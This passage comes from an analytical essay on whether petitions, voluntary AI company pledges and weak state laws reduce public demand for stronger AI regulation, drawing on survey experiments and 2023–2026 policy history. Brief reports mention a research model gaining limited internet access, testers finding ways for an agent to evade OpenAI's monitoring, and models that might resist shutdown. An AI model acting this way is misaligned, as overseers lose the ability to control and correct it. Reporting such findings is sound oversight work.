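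This shows that most token supporters do little more, but not that joining made them do less. If only 0.2% would have donated without joining, then joining did not reduce donations to the campaign. Members may also have donated elsewhere. And if 28% recruited at least one person, more than 300,000 people helped spread the message after joining, although they did so by inviting others to take a token step too.

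Surveys suggest the opposite, but they have the same weakness as the surveys of green habits. Lee and Hsieh cite a survey of 2,000 American adults in which people who took part in slacktivism were twice as likely to volunteer as people who didn't.

A campaign could get a better answer by trying Galizzi and Whitmarsh's randomised design on its own mailing list. It would invite a randomly chosen group to sign, then compare the share of people who contact a legislator in that group and in the group that wasn't invited. It would need about 13,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 9%. Large AI campaigns may have lists that long. The invited group would have to include people who ignored the invitation, or the test would repeat the problem in Lee and Hsieh's main comparison.

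### Recruiting people or replacing action

The Center for AI Safety said it wanted its statement to create common knowledge, meaning that people know something and also know that others know it. Before the statement, many researchers may have worried about extinction but kept quiet because they thought their colleagues would laugh at them. They could learn from a private survey that others agreed, but with a public list, everyone on it can also see that everyone else has seen it. A public list could therefore make speaking up safer even if signing had no effect on anyone's motivation.

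Organisers also get a way to contact signatories. The teacher left her email address and postcode, so Team Human can find out who represents her and ask her to call that representative. Signing would then be like agreeing to the small first request in a foot-in-the-door experiment.

Critics of slacktivism, such as the writer Evgeny Morozov, argue that easy online acts replace harder work by letting people feel they have made a difference. Some critics of the pause letter objected to its content instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. If he was right, the letter could have done harm by directing signatories towards a demand that wouldn't solve the problem, even if none of them became less active.

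Whether a petition prompts more further action than it replaces depends heavily on what organisers do with the names. Suppose 70,000 people sign a letter, and 2% of them would have called a legislator without it. If signing leads a tenth of those people not to call, the campaign loses 140 calls. If a later email persuades an extra 1% of all signatories to call, the campaign gains 700. Without any follow-up, it would only lose the 140.

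## Company safety pledges and public demand for regulation

If an AI company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities, people may decide that a law is less urgent. Researchers have tested whether voluntary commitments reduce support for laws in this way, mostly with promises by food, car and chemical companies. Their results conflict, for reasons that matter for AI.

### When a whole industry promises

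The strongest evidence for crowding out comes from *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018). The researchers surveyed 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group; 1,722 people who had signed an online climate petition about seven months earlier; 1,708 members of the public; and 923 government officials, most of them local.

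Each person first said whether the government should adopt a strict measure, such as a ban on plastic food packaging. The researchers then asked them to suppose that companies were voluntarily doing something milder, and asked about the strict measure again. They randomly varied whether the voluntary step was shallow or deep and whether all companies or only half took part. For packaging, the shallow step was 30% recycled content and the deep step was 70%. For cars, the strict measure was a law requiring 60 miles per gallon by 2020, and the companies would promise 40 or 50. Malhotra and colleagues counted 40 as shallow because it was close to the average existing rules already required.

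The table shows the change in support for the strict measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over the three issues each person considered.

| Group | All firms, deep | All firms, shallow | Half of firms, deep | Half of firms, shallow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audubon supporters | −20 | −14 | −3 | −2 |
| Petition signers | −18 | −11 | −1 | 0 |
| Officials | −12 | −9 | 0 | 0 |

The petition signers are the group most like the teacher. They had asked Congress for strong action on climate change, yet a modest step by a whole industry cut their support for strict environmental laws by 11 points. Members of the public also reacted to how many companies took part, but didn't distinguish between shallow and deep steps.

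In 2016 the researchers asked another 608 officials about different levels of company participation. Support for regulation fell by about 3 points when half the companies took part, 1 point at 55%, 5 at 75%, 8 at 95% and 13 when every company did. If opinion about AI worked the same way, support for a strict law would fall by perhaps 6 points if five of six leading developers signed a pledge, and by twice that if all six did.

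The order of the questions explains part of this pattern. Among Audubon supporters who first read about half the companies acting, support fell by 6 points for a deep step and 3 points for a shallow one. Those who had just considered the whole industry acting hardly changed their original view when then asked about half. In the news, people usually hear about one or two companies first, so the table may understate the effect of partial participation.

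In a summary for Stanford's business school, Malhotra (2019) describes simulated contests over regulation in which the side favouring strict rules won 68% of the time. That fell to 16% when all companies took a shallow step and to 4% when all took a deep one. A 10- or 15-point change in average support can have such a large effect if opinion starts out fairly evenly divided, but much less if most people are firmly on one side.

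The experiments have an important limitation as a guide to AI, because participants were told to assume that the companies would take the steps, even if they thought car makers break their promises. People who read an AI company's press release can doubt that the company will do what it says.

People asked the same question twice may change their answer simply because they think the researcher expects it. Malhotra and colleagues tested for this in 2018 with two more experiments, on insecticides and bluefin tuna, each with about 2,000 people. Some participants gave their opinion only once, after reading about the companies, and the effects among them were about the same.

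### When one company sets an example

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, studied company practices such as selling cage-free eggs and using wood from sustainably managed forests. In two studies, announcements that companies had changed their practices could increase public support for legislation rather than reduce it, though the effect depended on people's politics.

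In their experiments, Dana and Nadler asked about legislation that would require the practice companies had just adopted, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went much further than the companies had. If a supermarket switches to cage-free eggs and stays in business, that is a reason to make its competitors switch too. But a car maker's promise of 40 miles per gallon gives little reason to require 60, and may suggest that 40 is what a reasonable company can manage.

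If this explanation is right, AI companies' pledges should increase public support for some laws and reduce it for others. A law requiring all developers to publish safety policies looks practical when several already do, and California now has such a law. A ban on training more powerful systems goes far beyond anything the companies have promised, so it is more like the laws that lost support in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues.

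*Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) reports two preregistered experiments with more than 2,800 Americans, using real companies and real proposals. ("ESG" refers to companies' environmental, social and governance efforts.) In the first, reading about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on participants' support for a law requiring refundable deposits on bottles. The pledges made the company seem more moral and more credible, but didn't make its opinion of the law more persuasive.

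For their second experiment, Kim and colleagues chose conditions in which opinion should be easy to move. Few people have firm views about neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, and Malhotra and colleagues had found the most crowding out on this issue. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to reduce the use of these insecticides, along with a supporting message from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100, or a seventh of a standard deviation.

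People who read about Walmart were more likely to think the problem was already being fixed, and people who thought so supported regulation less. Those who read about Walmart also thought the company was less likely to oppose the new rules, and people who thought that supported regulation more. Kim and colleagues argue that such opposing effects usually leave total support about the same. Only the reading material was randomly assigned, so the links between these beliefs and support for regulation are correlations, which are weaker evidence than the 3-point rise.

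Kim and colleagues also repeated the insecticide scenario in which every manufacturer takes part. They found no significant effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check on the experimental material, support fell by less than 2 points, a marginally significant drop. This seriously weakens the claim that industry-wide promises reliably reduce demand for laws, since the issue was the same and the participants were again American.

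One possible reason is that companies now advertise their good works so widely that people take them for granted. If a participant already assumes that insecticide makers train farmers to protect bees, reading it in a survey shouldn't change her mind about a ban. Because of this concern, Kim and colleagues asked participants what they thought companies were already doing. In an experiment on AI pledges, an effect close to zero might likewise mean only that participants had already heard the promises.

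### When someone calls the promise greenwashing

An industry's critics might be able to reverse any crowding out by showing that its promises are empty. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested this with 2,112 Swiss adults. About half answered questions about supermarkets and plastic packaging, and the rest about car importers and electric vehicles. A control group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second group read about the companies' voluntary measures. A third read the same description, followed by what looked like a magazine article accusing the companies of exaggerating.

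People who read the accusation believed less strongly that the measures were effective, scoring 0.68 points lower than the control group on a seven-point scale, or about 0.4 standard deviations. But they were no more likely to want the government to cut plastic waste or car emissions by law. They were slightly more in favour of making companies report publicly on their efforts, by 0.16 points, than people who had read only the companies' side.

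Kolcava's second group also provides a direct test of crowding out. Reading about the supermarkets' measures lowered support for strict regulation by an estimated 0.13 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.38 to a rise of 0.12. For car importers, the estimate was a rise of 0.14. On a scale from 0 to 100, the largest fall in the supermarket interval is about 6 points, whereas Malhotra and colleagues found falls of 9 to 14 points among activists and officials when a whole industry took a shallow step.

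The Swiss participants may not have believed that the measures would help. Those who read the companies' side gave the companies more credit for trying, but they didn't rate the measures as more effective than the control group did. Malhotra and colleagues had asked people to suppose that the companies would do specific things. The two results suggest that a pledge weakens support for a law only if people expect the pledge to work, and many may not.

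Kolcava gives two reasons why voluntary action might reduce demand for a law. The more people think companies are doing, the less a law seems to add. Further improvement also seems more expensive, because companies have presumably made the cheap improvements already. The second reason conflicts with Kim and colleagues' finding that participants took Walmart's efforts as a sign that the company could cope with regulation. Which inference people make about AI may depend on the pledge. Publishing test results suggests that a company can afford to do so, but a claim to be doing everything possible already suggests that doing more would be very costly.

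In Switzerland too, the effect depended on people's politics. On the left, people who read about the companies' measures tended to become less supportive of regulation. On the right, they tended to become more supportive, though not significantly, and the accusation of greenwashing raised their support further. Kim and colleagues similarly cite research in which individual companies' commitments increased support for regulation, particularly among conservatives. People on the left may have had less room to increase their support because they already wanted strict rules. A pledge could therefore have no average effect on support for a law even if it turns away some of the law's keenest supporters and wins over some of its opponents.

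The accusation against supermarkets also led people to assign more responsibility to consumers, by 0.42 points. Kolcava suggests people may have felt they should make up for the companies' failure by buying less plastic, and so felt less need for the government to act. This is much less likely with AI, because the teacher can stop using a chatbot, but that would not protect her from an accident at the company that made it.

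### How far AI companies kept their promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined a year later. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The commitments were supposed to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

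Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence that each company had done what it promised. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

| | Score |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI (highest) | 83% |
| Average of 16 companies | 53% |
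| Apple (lowest) | 13% |
| Average for protecting model weights | 17% |

The companies scored lowest on security. On the three questions about model weights, they earned about eight of 48 possible points combined, and eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, earned none. The promise to protect model weights was one of the more important ones, because someone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

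A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, and most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything. A company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Some signatories mostly don't develop models, so a promise about protecting weights hardly applied to them. Apple had only about five months to act before the evidence cutoff.

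High scores are also hard to interpret. One question was whether the company advances AI safety research, which it can do without making any of its products safer. The scores also can't separate what companies did because of the commitments from what they would have done anyway. Nobody set up a way to monitor the commitments when the companies made them, so the public had little basis for deciding how much to rely on them.

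### Promises that companies can rewrite

The next round of commitments was stronger, at least as written. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to publish safety frameworks setting out which risks would be intolerable and what each company would do as its models approached them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. Four more companies signed later. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks.

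In the terms of Malhotra and colleagues, this was a fairly deep promise with broad but incomplete participation. But each company chose its own limits and could change them. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that would let it relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first check that doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind, by contrast, expanded its framework that September. It added the risk that a model could be misused to manipulate people on a large scale, and said more about models that might resist being shut down.

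Anthropic made the most prominent change. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026, it dropped the promise to pause regardless of what other companies did, arguing that stopping alone would do little good if less careful developers kept going. It replaced the promise with regular risk reports and a published list of safety goals. The argument is reasonable, and employees of several AI companies made a similar point about competition in *Pacing the Frontier* later that year. But anyone reassured by the original promise was relying on a commitment that lasted less than three years.

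News of a pledge may also reach more people than news of a later revision. Someone who read in 2023 that Anthropic would stop when its models became too dangerous, and never read about the change, would go on giving the company credit for the original pledge. None of the experiments on voluntary programmes tested this, because participants answered right after reading. Kolcava's results suggest that even people who hear bad news about a promise may lower their opinion of the company without asking for a law.

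### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training.) The company wanted time to improve its security and alignment work, which aims to make models behave as intended. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

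Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the delay. The postponement is so much shorter because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and the model it starts training in January can use whatever the company learns in the meantime. Other developers also haven't stopped, and one of them might reach the dangerous capabilities first.

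Whether the delay is a token response depends on its purpose. If the only aim is to postpone the date on which AI becomes dangerous, two or three days is close to nothing, even if the delay costs the company a great deal. But Anthropic said it wanted to use the time for security and alignment. Six weeks of work that makes a model harder to steal could be worth having even if the model arrives on almost the same day. The value of that work depends on what the company's staff get done by January, which the announcement can't show.

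Readers could easily overestimate the delay, because a headline like "AI company halts training for six weeks" sounds like six weeks of extra safety for everyone, and few who see it will go on to read a forecast. But Anthropic is only one of several companies, and Malhotra and colleagues found little crowding out when only some companies acted. The delay might even help the case for regulation, as Walmart's efforts did, if people take it as a sign that a leading developer can slow down.

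Demand for laws would be more likely to weaken if people thought the whole industry was slowing down. OpenAI had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The two companies made their decisions separately and for different reasons, and OpenAI's pause ended at least two months before Anthropic announced its delay. But someone who vaguely remembers both stories might think that the leading companies have agreed to slow down.

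### Letting outsiders check

Outsiders can't see whether a company has started pretraining, so the public mostly has to take Amodei's word for it. A few outsiders now have better access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

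This kind of access has already produced information that Wang and colleagues couldn't have found in company documents. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents. METR reported in October that they had found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that when the testing began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

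METR has contradicted Anthropic too. In November it said that the company's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore know what METR concluded but can't check most of the reasons. They also depend on the companies' continued cooperation, since in most places no law requires it. (Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.)

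Outside checks make a pledge more useful, but they could also make it more likely to reduce support for laws. If people lose interest in regulation only when they believe a promise is working, a promise checked by METR should have more effect than a press release. The nearest evidence is from Kim and colleagues, who added a message from Friends of the Earth to make Walmart's efforts more believable and found that support for regulation still rose slightly. Unlike that endorsement, an outside evaluation can also show that a company is falling short, as METR's did.

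### Trust in AI companies

Pledges might also gradually weaken support for laws by making people trust AI companies more. In a nationally representative American survey from 2023, people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions such as slowing down AI development or banning some advanced systems (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*). People who trusted the government more, or who saw AI as riskier, were more inclined to support such restrictions.

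Bullock and colleagues had predicted this based on other industries. People who trust the fuel industry, for instance, are less supportive of rules about gasoline supply. As with the surveys of green habits, though, the link may not be causal. People who already think AI needs strict rules may distrust the companies for resisting them. A July 2026 study of seven countries found no significant link between trust in AI companies and support for regulation, so the American result may not apply elsewhere.

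Even if trust in AI companies reduces support for regulation, a pledge might lower that support only slightly. Suppose a pledge raises trust by 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of extra trust lowers support by 0.2 standard deviations. The pledge would then lower support by 0.04 standard deviations, and an experiment would need nearly 10,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. A long series of pledges could have a larger total effect, unless people learn to discount them.

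### An experiment nobody has published

No published experiment appears to have shown people an AI company's safety pledge and then measured their support for AI laws. The existing evidence on how pledges affect support for laws comes from other industries, where people can often picture the harm and have some idea of what the company is promising. Most people can judge whether a bottle contains recycled plastic, but few can judge whether a company has tested an AI model well enough. People may therefore rely more on an AI company's reputation, or dismiss its promise altogether.

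Building on the earlier experiments, researchers could randomly assign people to read about no pledge, a pledge by one company, or the same pledge by every leading developer. They could then measure support for two laws, one that makes the pledge compulsory for everyone and one that goes much further, such as a ban on training more powerful systems. If Dana and Nadler's results differ from those of Malhotra and colleagues because of how far the law goes beyond the pledge, reading about the pledge should raise support for the first law and lower it for the second. Another group could read the pledge together with the companies' scores from Wang and colleagues, to test whether a record of partial compliance changes the effect.

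About 700 people in each group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, roughly the size that Kim and colleagues found. The researchers should ask people how worried they are about AI as well as how well they think the pledge will work, because someone can be impressed by a pledge and still be worried. They should ask again a few weeks later, and they should include some legislators and their staff. Companies most need to persuade officials, and in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, an industry's promises lowered officials' support for strict laws as well.

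## Backing one law and support for further laws

A weak law, like a company's pledge, might make people less interested in a stronger law. Researchers have tested this mostly with climate policies. For AI, the main evidence so far is the order in which legislators have acted.

### A green default and a carbon tax

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published the most direct test in 2019. They asked Americans to decide, as imagined policymakers, whether to introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some participants could also choose a much milder measure, a green energy default, which would require large electricity providers to enrol customers in a renewable plan unless the customers opted out.

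In the first three experiments, people chose from a menu with or without the default. In the last three, some people decided on the default before considering the tax. The table shows the share who chose the tax, including those who chose both measures.

| Experiment | Tax alone or first | Default also available or first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 55% |
| 2, ordinary description of the tax | 72% | 63% |
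| 2, costs to consumers stressed | 46% | 38% |
| 3, green energy default | 45% | 26% |
| 3, pension default | 44% | 44% |
| 4 | 61% | 43% |
| 5, public policy graduates | 76% | 59% |
| 6 | 70% | 60% |

The three smallest drops, of eight or nine points, aren't statistically significant on their own. The researchers pooled the environmental comparisons and estimated an average effect of 0.30 standard deviations (95% interval 0.22 to 0.37). Support also fell among the public policy graduates who had worked in jobs that influenced policy.

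In the sixth experiment, the researchers told some people that the default would have only a small effect and that most carbon emissions come from other sources. Of those told this before deciding on the tax, 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% of those who considered the default without this information. Support for the default itself hardly changed. The message may simply have made the tax more attractive by giving people a reason to want a broad one. The researchers didn't give the message to anyone who hadn't been offered the default, which would have helped test this explanation. It is therefore uncertain whether campaigners could build support for further laws by welcoming a weak law while saying how little it does.

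The researchers think the default gives people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. The default reduced support for the tax by about eight points whether or not the description stressed the tax's costs. If people were only trying to avoid those costs, the drop should have been larger when the costs were stressed. Some participants may also have had a sensible reason to switch. When the tax was the only option, rejecting it meant the government would do nothing. Someone who prefers the default to the tax, and the tax to nothing, would choose the tax when it was offered alone and the default when both were offered.

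Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein also considered single-action bias, which they treated as a reluctance to adopt two policies on one issue. If that were the cause, people who had just decided on the tax should have been less likely to support the default. In the fourth experiment, 87% supported the default when the tax came first and 84% when the default came first. This counts against a general habit of stopping after one policy. It is weaker evidence against the idea that supporting one policy relieves worry and so reduces support for a second, because the researchers did not measure worry and the default was so painless that even a relieved person had little reason to refuse it.

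### Later tests with mixed results

Hagmann, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Costly Distractions*, propose that attention could produce a similar effect. In two preregistered experiments with 1,800 people, some participants learned about policies aimed at individual behaviour, such as awareness campaigns, and others learned about taxes and mandates. Those who learned about individual behaviour were more likely to suggest such policies themselves and to hold individuals responsible for the problem. They were also more likely to donate to a group that educates individuals than to one that seeks systemic reform. Some of the difference may have arisen because reading about taxes made the other participants keener on systemic reform.

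Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, found no such effect in Iran or Australia. They had 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students rate ten climate measures, and varied the mix of lifestyle changes and government policies. In a second experiment, 624 Australian adults rated only lifestyle changes, rated only government policies, or took a science quiz. Support for government policies was about the same in every group.

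The second Australian experiment had roughly 208 people in each group, enough to detect an effect of 0.30 about 86% of the time, so it is fairly good evidence that merely reading about small measures doesn't reduce support by that much. But participants only rated the measures, whereas Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein had people decide whether to adopt one. This difference could matter if people relax because they think the government has done something.

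In 2017, Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues came closer to testing the role of worry by having Americans read about technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Some descriptions made climate change seem less threatening, and people who felt less threatened were less supportive of cutting emissions, though this second link is only a correlation.

### The public as a thermostat

Demand for new laws can also fall because people have got some of what they wanted. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compares public opinion to a thermostat, which stops calling for heat as the room approaches the right temperature. In its simplest form, the model is:

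demand for more policy = preferred level of policy − current level of policy

Wlezien tested it on American public spending from 1977 to 1991. Annual surveys asked whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount in various areas. He subtracted the percentage who said "too much" from the percentage who said "too little", then compared changes in the result with changes in the budget.

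When the defence budget rose by 1% after inflation, net support for more defence spending fell by 2.7 percentage points. A 1% rise in total social spending reduced net support for more social spending by only 0.18 points. Support did not respond reliably to environmental spending alone. Wlezien suggests that people hear a lot about the defence budget but little about the budgets of particular social programmes. The defence estimate rests on only 15 yearly changes, although it held up when he left out the years with the largest increases.

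The preferred level can also change. Wlezien's defence equation implies that, if Americans' feelings about the Soviet Union had stayed the same, the budget would have had to grow by about 4.3% a year to keep demand from rising. If AI becomes more dangerous each year, people may likewise want stricter rules faster than legislators pass them. Demand could then keep rising after a new law, though less than it would have without the law.

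A thermostatic fall in demand isn't a bias. Someone who wanted outside audits of AI companies and got them has good reason to ask for less. But people can respond only to the policy they think they have, so the model needs the perceived level in place of the actual one. Suppose the Ohio teacher would like AI rules with a strictness of 70 on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Situation | Actual strictness | Strictness she perceives | Her demand for more | Actual shortfall |
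| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any new law | 10 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Strong law, judged correctly | 40 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Weak law, judged correctly | 15 | 15 | 55 | 55 |
| Weak law, overestimated | 15 | 40 | 30 | 55 |

When she overestimates the weak law, it lowers her demand by 30 points, as much as the strong law does, but closes only 5 points of the gap. To tell the two cases apart, a pollster would have to ask what she thinks the law requires as well as whether she wants stricter rules. Telling her that the weak law does very little should raise her demand back to 55, much as information about the default's small effect seemed to restore support for the carbon tax.

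News coverage probably determines much of what people perceive. In the Niskanen Center podcast interview *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Stuart Soroka and Wlezien report that television and newspapers give a good signal of which way national policy is heading. People may still not learn how far it has moved. Several news reports on Illinois's 2026 AI law called it "landmark" in the headline. A reader can learn from that word that something important happened, but not whether the state can stop a dangerous model.

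### How one law can prepare for the next

Many climate policy researchers expect a first law to make later ones easier to pass. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) explains that early climate policies threaten powerful industries before strong interest groups exist to defend the policies. It recommends that the first policies build up new interest groups and win over existing ones, so that later policies have more support. *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea, known as policy sequencing, to climate policy in Germany and California. A subsidy for solar panels, for instance, creates an industry whose companies and workers benefit from a later carbon price.

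Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world’s largest emitters*, found a consistent pattern of policy sequences leading towards carbon pricing in data on the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. This pattern would fit early policies helping later ones to pass, but governments might also pass easier policies before harder ones even if the early ones made no difference.

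Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy*, looked for the effect among Swiss voters just before they narrowly rejected a climate law in a June 2021 referendum. Voters who thought earlier climate policies had worked were more supportive of higher carbon prices. The link was especially clear among conservatives and people who didn't see climate change as a pressing issue. People in areas with more electric car charging stations were also more supportive of a carbon price on transport. These links are correlations, and people who like climate policy may judge past policies more kindly.

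In the thermostat equation, a successful first law raises the level of policy that people think they have, but it may also raise the level they want by showing that rules work and cost less than they feared. If the teacher correctly judges the weak law to be at 15, but its success raises her preferred strictness from 70 to 80, her demand for more becomes 65, which is higher than it was before the law.

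AI laws could also lead groups other than ordinary voters to support further laws. Auditors would have a business interest in wider audit requirements, officials who read incident reports would learn which rules are missing, and companies that already comply might want the same rules for their competitors. But those companies might also defend a weak law as the most anyone should have to do.

### From SB 1047 to SB 315

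California's legislature passed the first of these AI bills, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and undergo yearly outside audits. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because he thought a law covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security". His concern resembles the general worry about weak laws, but the veto left California without the bill's protections.

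| Law | Timing | Main requirements | Important gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, California | Signed September 2025, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, reports of serious incidents within 15 days, whistleblower protections | No outside audits, no ban on dangerous releases |
| RAISE Act, New York | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | No outside audits, no ban on dangerous releases |
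| SB 315, Illinois | Signed July 2026, takes effect January 2027 | Risk reporting, annual independent audits | Audits don't start until 2028 |

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was removed in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul.

Illinois restored an important part of SB 1047. *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) reports that the bill requires independent audits of developers' safety practices and passed with broad support. An auditor could find that a company is ignoring its own safety plan, which a published framework alone wouldn't reveal, but that finding wouldn't by itself give the auditor power to stop a release.

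The strongest bill came first and failed, the next two laws left out its audits and its ban, and the fourth brought back the audits, so the sequence doesn't run steadily from weak to strong. The audits may have returned because the milder laws prepared the way for stricter ones, as the sequencing argument predicts, or because AI had become more alarming by 2026.

### Who kept going

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53 a few months after the veto. Two advocacy groups, Encode and Economic Security California Action, sponsored both bills. Wiener and both groups kept trying after SB 1047 failed, but they had no success yet that could have made them complacent. The period after SB 53 passed is therefore a better test of single-action bias.

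In September 2026, with three state laws signed, the coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation was still asking the Senate for binding standards. When he signed SB 315, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), although some were meant to help the industry grow.

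Three laws in three states are weaker evidence against single-action bias than they seem. Each was its legislature's first major step on frontier AI, so legislators had no earlier major law of their own that could have made another feel unnecessary. A better test would be whether California, now that it has SB 53, goes on to require audits or ban dangerous releases.

Professional campaigners are also a poor guide to how the teacher will behave. Their jobs and funding depend on continuing to campaign, and they know what each law leaves out. Even if they felt much calmer after a law was signed, they would still have another bill to work on.

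### Overrides and delays

A first law can also block later ones without changing anyone's opinion. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft AI bill. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states, for three years, from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced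 AI. If that group was right, states would be unable to fill the gaps during those three years, however worried their voters became.

Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft in September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws. The power to block releases goes well beyond what California and New York require. Whether it would be worth losing the state laws depends on how readily officials would use it.

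European legislators passed a broad law, the AI Act, and then came under pressure to slow it down. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, it proposed a delay from August 2027 to as late as August 2028. It argued that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. The proposal kept the main duties for developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

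As with a company's revised pledge, many people who heard about the AI Act may never hear about the delay. In the thermostat model, actual policy would weaken while perceived policy stayed the same, so demand wouldn't rise to compensate. Companies and campaigners are less likely to miss such changes because they follow the timetable closely, and some companies had pushed for the delay.

### What the laws did to public demand

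The history of these laws can't show whether they made the wider public less interested in further regulation. To find out, researchers would need to know what rules people thought were in place before and after each law, and how much more regulation they wanted at each point. Many people may never have heard of SB 53 or the RAISE Act, in which case the laws could hardly have reassured them. Wlezien's results for particular social programmes suggest that people often don't respond to policies they hear little about.

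Even good surveys can fail to measure whether backing one law affects support for further laws. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, three months after Newsom signed SB 53. Support for regulating AI was strong in all seven and highest in China, Britain and the United States. It was somewhat lower in Germany, where the AI Act applies, than in Britain, which has no comparable law. China already had many AI rules, so the results don't consistently show that existing regulation reduces demand for more, as the difference between Germany and Britain might suggest.

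The survey asked whether AI "requires regulation", not whether people wanted more regulation than they had. A German who was satisfied with the AI Act and a Briton who wanted a first law could both strongly agree. The question comes closer to measuring the preferred level of regulation in Wlezien's equation than the demand for more, so agreement could stay high even if new laws were satisfying that demand. Wlezien's surveys avoided this problem by asking whether the government was doing too much or too little.

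## Public concern about AI after letters, pledges and laws

Polls taken after the letters, pledges and laws mostly don't show public concern about AI falling. It should have fallen if those responses had used up much of the concern. Americans were more concerned in 2026 than before the first prominent letters of 2023, and the one large fall in between had almost completely reversed by May 2026. But these polls cover the whole country, so they provide little evidence about the few people who signed something or had heard of a pledge.

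### Readings before and after each event

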